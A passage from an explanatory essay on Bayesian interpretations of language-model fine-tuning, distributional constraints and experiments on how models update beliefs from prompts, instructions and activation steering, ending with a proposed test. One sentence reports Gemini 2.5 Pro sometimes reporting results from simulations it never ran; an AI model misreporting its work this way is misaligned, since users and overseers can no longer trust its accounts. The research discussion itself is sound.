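| Average reward | 0.60 | 0.69 | 1.10 | 1.56 | 2.00 |

Korbak and colleagues read the same formula as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. For β = 1, the likelihood can be treated as the chance that a reviewer accepts a draft. She accepts every refund offer, 37% of plain apologies and 14% of curt replies. Out of 1,000 drafts from the original model, she accepts 100 refund offers, 147 plain apologies and 68 curt replies. These make up 32%, 47% and 21% of the accepted drafts, the same shares as in the table, so the trained model is the original model conditioned on her acceptance. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats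 the proof for everything an agent does during a task, and notes that the proof is mathematically the same as the standard argument for variational inference, a way of approximating posteriors.

The Bayesian reading is easy to obtain because, on a finite list of texts, some reviewer could turn the original model into any other distribution that adds no new texts. Similarly, a message model built after the event can justify almost any belief. The reading is still useful in practice because it separates the designer's choice of a target distribution from her later choice of a method for approximating it. If the trained model misbehaves, she can ask whether the reward was wrong or the training fell short of the target.

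Korbak and colleagues say their account doesn't yet explain the earlier finding that reward grew roughly with the square root of the relative entropy during training. The formula predicts this for small changes, because doubling 1/β roughly doubles the gain in reward and quadruples the relative entropy. But the formula describes the optimum, which a real training run may never reach. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from the original.

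### Constraints on a model's overall output

A reward scores one text at a time, so it can't directly express a requirement such as "half of the biographies should be about women". *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) treats such a requirement as a constraint on the model's whole distribution of texts and applies MRE, with the original model as the prior.

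Suppose a category, such as biographies of women, makes up 10% of a model's texts and the designer wants it to make up 50%. MRE multiplies the probability of every text in the category by 0.5/0.1 = 5, and that of every other text by 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. Texts within the category keep their old proportions, so if one in twenty of these biographies was about a chemist before the update, one in twenty still is afterwards.

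A reward of 1 for each text in the category has the same effect if β is 0.46. However, the designer can work out that β only if she knows the category started at 10%. If it had started at 30%, the same reward and β would have raised it to 79%, whereas the constraint gives 50% from either starting point.

Khalifa and colleagues find the multipliers by drawing a large sample of texts from the original model, weighting each text by exp(λf), and adjusting λ until the weighted sample meets the target. This is fairly easy, but training a new network to produce texts in the right proportions is hard. They tested the method on a version of GPT-2 that wrote Wikipedia-style biographies.

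| Subject of the biography | Before | Target | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women (only constraint) | 7% | 50% | about 36% |
| Art | about 10% | 40% | 32% |
| Science | 1.5% | 40% | 20% |
| Business | 11% | 10% | 10% |
| Sports | 20% | 10% | 12% |

The last four rows come from a single model with four constraints. The method moved every share in the right direction, but the shares that were meant to increase a lot ended well short of their targets. This may be partly because the search for λ stopped once a single share was within ten percentage points of its target.

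Training with a KL penalty produced less varied text. When Khalifa and colleagues used it to make GPT-2 write very positive sentences, two sentences made up about 80% of 10,000 samples. The reward was the same for all very positive sentences, so the optimum would have kept them in their original proportions, but the training didn't reach it. *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (2021) returns to how to draw texts from the target distribution, with an example in which every biography is of a scientist and half are of women.

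The effect of such a constraint depends on its wording. If the designer asks only that half of the *scientists'* biographies be about women, she constrains a conditional probability, and MRE will also make biographies of scientists rarer, just as it lowered the probability of billing messages. If 10% of those biographies had been about women before the update, the odds that a biography is about a scientist would fall by 40%. She can prevent this by also fixing the share of biographies that are about scientists.

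### What training does to a model's beliefs

These formulas describe how often a model produces each text. A model that writes half of its biographies about women need not give a probability of 1/2 that the next Nobel laureate in physics will be a woman. Its designers may want more varied biographies, in which case the constraint limits what the model writes rather than what it believes.

The Bayesian reading can obscure this difference. Suppose customers ask whether a spare lid is in stock, and the assistant answers "definitely" 20% of the time and "probably" 80% of the time. Reviewers prefer confident answers, so "definitely" gets a reward of 1 and "probably" gets 0. With β = 0.5, updating on this reward raises the share of "definitely" to 65%, although the assistant has learned nothing about whether the lid is in stock.

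Even so, training can change more than the designer intended, because a network uses the same weights for every prompt. The formula can't predict the unintended changes in a real network, so the designer has to look for them in the model's answers to other questions or in its internal activations.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, built a specification into language models that recommend flights and tested how the models updated. In each of five rounds, the model chooses among three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, then learns which one the user prefers. An ideal Bayesian assistant would keep probabilities for the user's possible preferences and update them after every round. The researchers compared two copies of Gemma 2 9B, one trained on the Bayesian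 assistant's recommendations, including the wrong ones, and the other trained on the flights that users actually preferred.

The copy trained on the Bayesian recommendations agreed with the Bayesian assistant 84% of the time, and the other copy 69%. The untrained model agreed about a third of the time, as expected by chance. This measure favours the first copy because it was trained on the Bayesian assistant's choices, so the tests of the models' internals are more informative.

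Tsvilodub and colleagues used simple classifiers to read each copy's beliefs about the user from its activations, then calculated the best flight given those beliefs. This raised agreement only from 84% to 86% for the Bayesian-trained copy, but from 69% to 78% for the other, so the other copy's activations held information that its recommendations didn't use. The researchers also replaced parts of the activations with patterns typical of a different preference. The Bayesian-trained copy then gave the recommendation implied by the new preference 77% of the time, compared with 52% for the other copy, which is about what guessing would achieve. These scores give equal weight to cases where the recommendation should change and cases where it shouldn't.

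A designer could apply this to the shop by training the assistant on the best guess from each customer's message alone, which would teach it how much evidence a message provides. If she trained it on what each customer turned out to want, many of the answers would depend on facts that nobody could have found in the message.

The Bayesian-trained copy seems to work out its belief afresh from the text each round instead of revising a running belief, which matters for how it handles instructions in a prompt. When the researchers blocked the connections it would need to gather evidence from all rounds at once, leaving only a route from each round to the next, its agreement fell to 56%. When they blocked that route and left the other connections in place, it fell only to 68%.

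### Updating on evidence in the prompt

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) compares language models' updates with those that Bayes' theorem requires given the models' own probabilities. In one example, a speaker says "I prefer reading social observers" and then names a favourite author. The researchers measured the probability the model assigned to the remark if the speaker admired Jane Austen, and if the speaker admired Shakespeare. The ratio of these probabilities is the factor by which the remark should change the odds between the two authors. The researchers compared this factor with the actual change in 6,460 such cases.

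The correlation between the required and actual changes, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.48 for the smallest version of GPT-2 and 0.74 for a 15-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, and it generally rose with model size. But every model changed its odds too little. For the Qwen model, evidence that should have multiplied the odds by 10 multiplied them by about 3 on average. Imran and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the remarks were much less probable than the authors' names. Random error in the measured factors would also make the changes look too small. All of these models had only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, so the results are weak evidence about current assistants.

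Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested newer models with and without reasoning, the text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers. They first looked for sets of bets that a model would accept but that together guaranteed it a loss. When they asked about related events in separate conversations, they found such bets in more than half of the cases for almost every model and type of inconsistency. When they asked within one conversation, the figure fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

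They then gave models evidence piece by piece. In a game of 20 Questions about animals, they judged each model's updates against its own estimates of how likely each answer was for each animal. In another game, ProteinWorld, models had to identify which of eight invented proteins they were testing. The prompt supplied the prior and the exact probabilities needed to calculate the posterior.

| Task | Conditions | Result |
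|---|---|---|
| 20 Questions and simple ProteinWorld | no reasoning | probability of the right answer ends over 30 points below an ideal Bayesian agent's |
| 20 Questions | reasoning | much better; Gemma 4 31B mostly consistent for up to 10 questions |
| Simple ProteinWorld | reasoning | almost exactly the right posterior |
| Hard ProteinWorld | reasoning | large errors |
| Hard ProteinWorld | reasoning and a Python program | close to the right posterior |

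The hard version has no exact formula, so a model has to estimate the posterior by simulation. When Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't run programs, it identified the need for simulation but sometimes reported results from simulations it had never run. When it had Python, it wrote and ran a suitable program. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, so today's best models should do at least as well.

These results suggest that an assistant that can reason and run code can now do the arithmetic that proper conditioning requires. But ProteinWorld gives the language model everything that a message model would contain. A shop manager who writes "treat all such requests as refunds" doesn't say how likely he was to write that in each situation, and Filbry and colleagues didn't test whether models can judge this themselves.

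A prompt can also specify which updating rule a model should use. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) had models act as the court in real trials from London's Old Bailey, and gave them formulas for updating on the evidence. One formula was Bayes' rule, another was a weighted average of the Bayesian posterior and a fixed belief, and a third put adjustable weights on the prior and the evidence. Large models could approximate these rules, but small ones couldn't until the researchers trained them to. All of these rules are for updating on evidence, and none covers updating on a constraint.

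### Evidence, reports, instructions and edited activations

In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) come closest to comparing a constraint with evidence. They gave models the same belief about a coin in several ways, then showed them the same new tosses. The prompt listed the earlier tosses, summarised them as counts, quoted a source who reported the probability of heads, or instructed the model to assume that probability.

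A belief's weight is the number of new tosses it is worth. Suppose a model that starts with a uniform prior thinks heads has a probability of 0.5, then sees 4 heads in 16 tosses. Its estimate should drop to 0.45 if the belief came from 64 earlier tosses, and to 0.35 if it came from 8. A belief based on 64 tosses should have a weight of 64, and an instruction to assume a probability should have infinite weight, because no toss can change it.

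Li and colleagues asked the models for their belief in two ways, as the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses and as the probability that the next toss is heads. The answers should agree, but the choice of question had a large effect on the weights, as three of the models show.

| Model | Reported probability, next 100 | Reported probability, next toss | Instructed probability, next 100 | Instructed probability, next toss |
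|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | not revised | 54 | not revised | about 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 95 | 6 | not revised | 433 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 11 | 4 | not revised | 163 |

Of the six models that Li and colleagues ran themselves, four revised an instructed probability when asked about the next toss, but none did when asked about 100 tosses. A model that gave an instruction to assume 0.8 the weight of 50 tosses would lower its estimate to 0.67 after 4 heads in 16 tosses. The weights are averages over prompts that ranged from "Assume that" to an order to keep the figure "regardless of any observations". A model might fairly read the mildest wording as a starting point, but that doesn't explain why changing the question made such a difference.

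The models also weighed the same evidence differently depending on how the prompt presented it. Across nine models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, 64 tosses had a weight of 20 to 53 when the prompt listed them and 9 to 151 when it gave only the counts. The larger models were no more accurate. When three of the models reasoned before answering, the errors almost disappeared, and the weight was between 58 and 67 for both lists and counts. These models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total.

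Li and colleagues conclude that a model holds an answer without the evidence behind it, and rereads the text each time to recover how much weight that evidence carries. This conclusion fits the flight experiment. It also supports having the assistant consult its written list of constraints before it answers, and including the sample size of every figure in that list.

A designer can also change a model's activations directly, which is called steering. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, compared this with giving examples in the prompt. They wanted Llama 3.1 8B to answer yes-or-no questions as a certain kind of person would, such as a narcissist. They gave it up to 128 examples of such answers while also adding a vector to its activations. If N is the number of examples and m is the strength of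 the vector, the log odds that the model answers in character are roughly

b + a × m + γ × N^(1 − α)

where b reflects the model's initial tendency, and a, γ and α are numbers fitted to its behaviour. On data left out of the fitting, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities.

Bigelow and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating in which steering changes the prior and examples supply evidence. Later examples count for less than earlier ones. Suppose, for illustration, that b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the model reaches even odds of answering in character after 36 examples, because the square root of 36 is 6, which offsets b. If steering adds 2 to the log odds, it reaches even odds after 16.

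Steering of this kind multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, and the odds still change with the evidence. It is a poor way to impose a constraint such as "the probability is 0.8", because the required factor would depend on everything else in the prompt. Li and colleagues found that changing the activations only once, at the end of a list of tosses, could be even weaker. In Llama 3.1 8B, at most 12% of the change remained after 16 new tosses, compared with 42% of the effect of real tosses. In Qwen3.8 27B, 34% to 61% of the change remained, compared with 29% for real tosses. A designer who checks only the model's next answer would miss this difference.

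### A test for constraints

None of these studies requires a model to work out the consequences of a constraint. Li and colleagues used a coin, which has only two outcomes, so every rule that satisfies the constraint gives the same answer. To tell the rules apart, a test needs at least three possibilities, a known prior, and questions about something the instruction doesn't mention.

A researcher could build a test from the shop and support desk examples. Each prompt would start with past records to make the prior clear.

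| Records in the prompt | Then the manager writes | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of messages concern billing, and half of those are refund requests | "9 in 10 billing messages are refund requests" | How likely is the next message to concern billing? | 0.41 under MRE; 0.50 if the line says nothing about the share of billing |
| Of 100 returns, 40 are cracked in dented boxes, 10 cracked in intact boxes, 10 sound in dented boxes, 40 sound in intact boxes | "80% of returns are cracked" and "30% are in dented boxes", in either order | How likely is a return to be cracked? | 0.80 in both orders if both lines hold; 0.63 when the dents come second if each line is applied in turn |
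| The same 100 returns | the same two lines, cracks first, then "ignore the 80%, it came from the wrong spreadsheet" | The same | 0.38 if the line has no effect; 0.63 if it lingers; 0.80 if it still holds |
| Of 40 returns, 20 are cracked | either "48 of another 60 returns were cracked" or "for this estimate, assume 80% are cracked"; then 5 of 20 new returns are cracked | What is the estimate, and how likely is the next return really to be cracked? | 0.61 for both after the report; 0.80 and 0.42 after the assumption |

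In the first test, neither 0.41 nor 0.50 is right in every situation, so the researcher should add versions that explain where the figure came from. The probability should be 0.36 if most other billing questions now go to a separate address, and 0.83 if double charges have multiplied the refund requests. A model that gives 0.50 in all three versions is applying a fixed rule regardless of the explanation.

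Repeating the first test with figures from 1 in 10 to 9 in 10 would also reveal any predictable drift. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes a 2024 study that found models violated the expected-posterior condition, also called the "martingale property", when predicting simple random sequences. The shop test would check whether models also violate it when they update on instructions.

The fairest way to test a withdrawn instruction is to compare the model's answers in two conversations, one that contains the 80% line and its withdrawal and another that never mentions either. If the answers differ, the withdrawn line still has an effect. This comparison works even if the model gets the arithmetic wrong, as models without reasoning often will.

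The differences have to be large enough to measure. In the coin experiments, Qwen3 8B's estimate varied by 5 percentage points on average across four wordings of the same list of tosses. With "3 in 4" in the prompt, MRE and a fixed share of billing would give answers only 3 points apart, so the test uses "9 in 10". The researcher should also test several wordings of each prompt, with and without reasoning.

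She should ask for decisions as well as probabilities. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) compares the beliefs that models report with their actions, and separately checks whether those beliefs form a consistent set of probabilities. A support assistant might report that 50% of messages concern billing but sort ambiguous ones as if only 40% did, and the sorting matters more to the company.

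The same questions would show how training has affected a model. Li and colleagues suggest training one copy of a model on examples and another directly on the probability that those examples imply. If both copies then give an estimate that 80% of returns are cracked, the researcher can show each one 20 new returns, 5 of them cracked. If the copy trained on the probability still answers 80% when asked for its actual estimate, the training has made it treat a belief as a rule.
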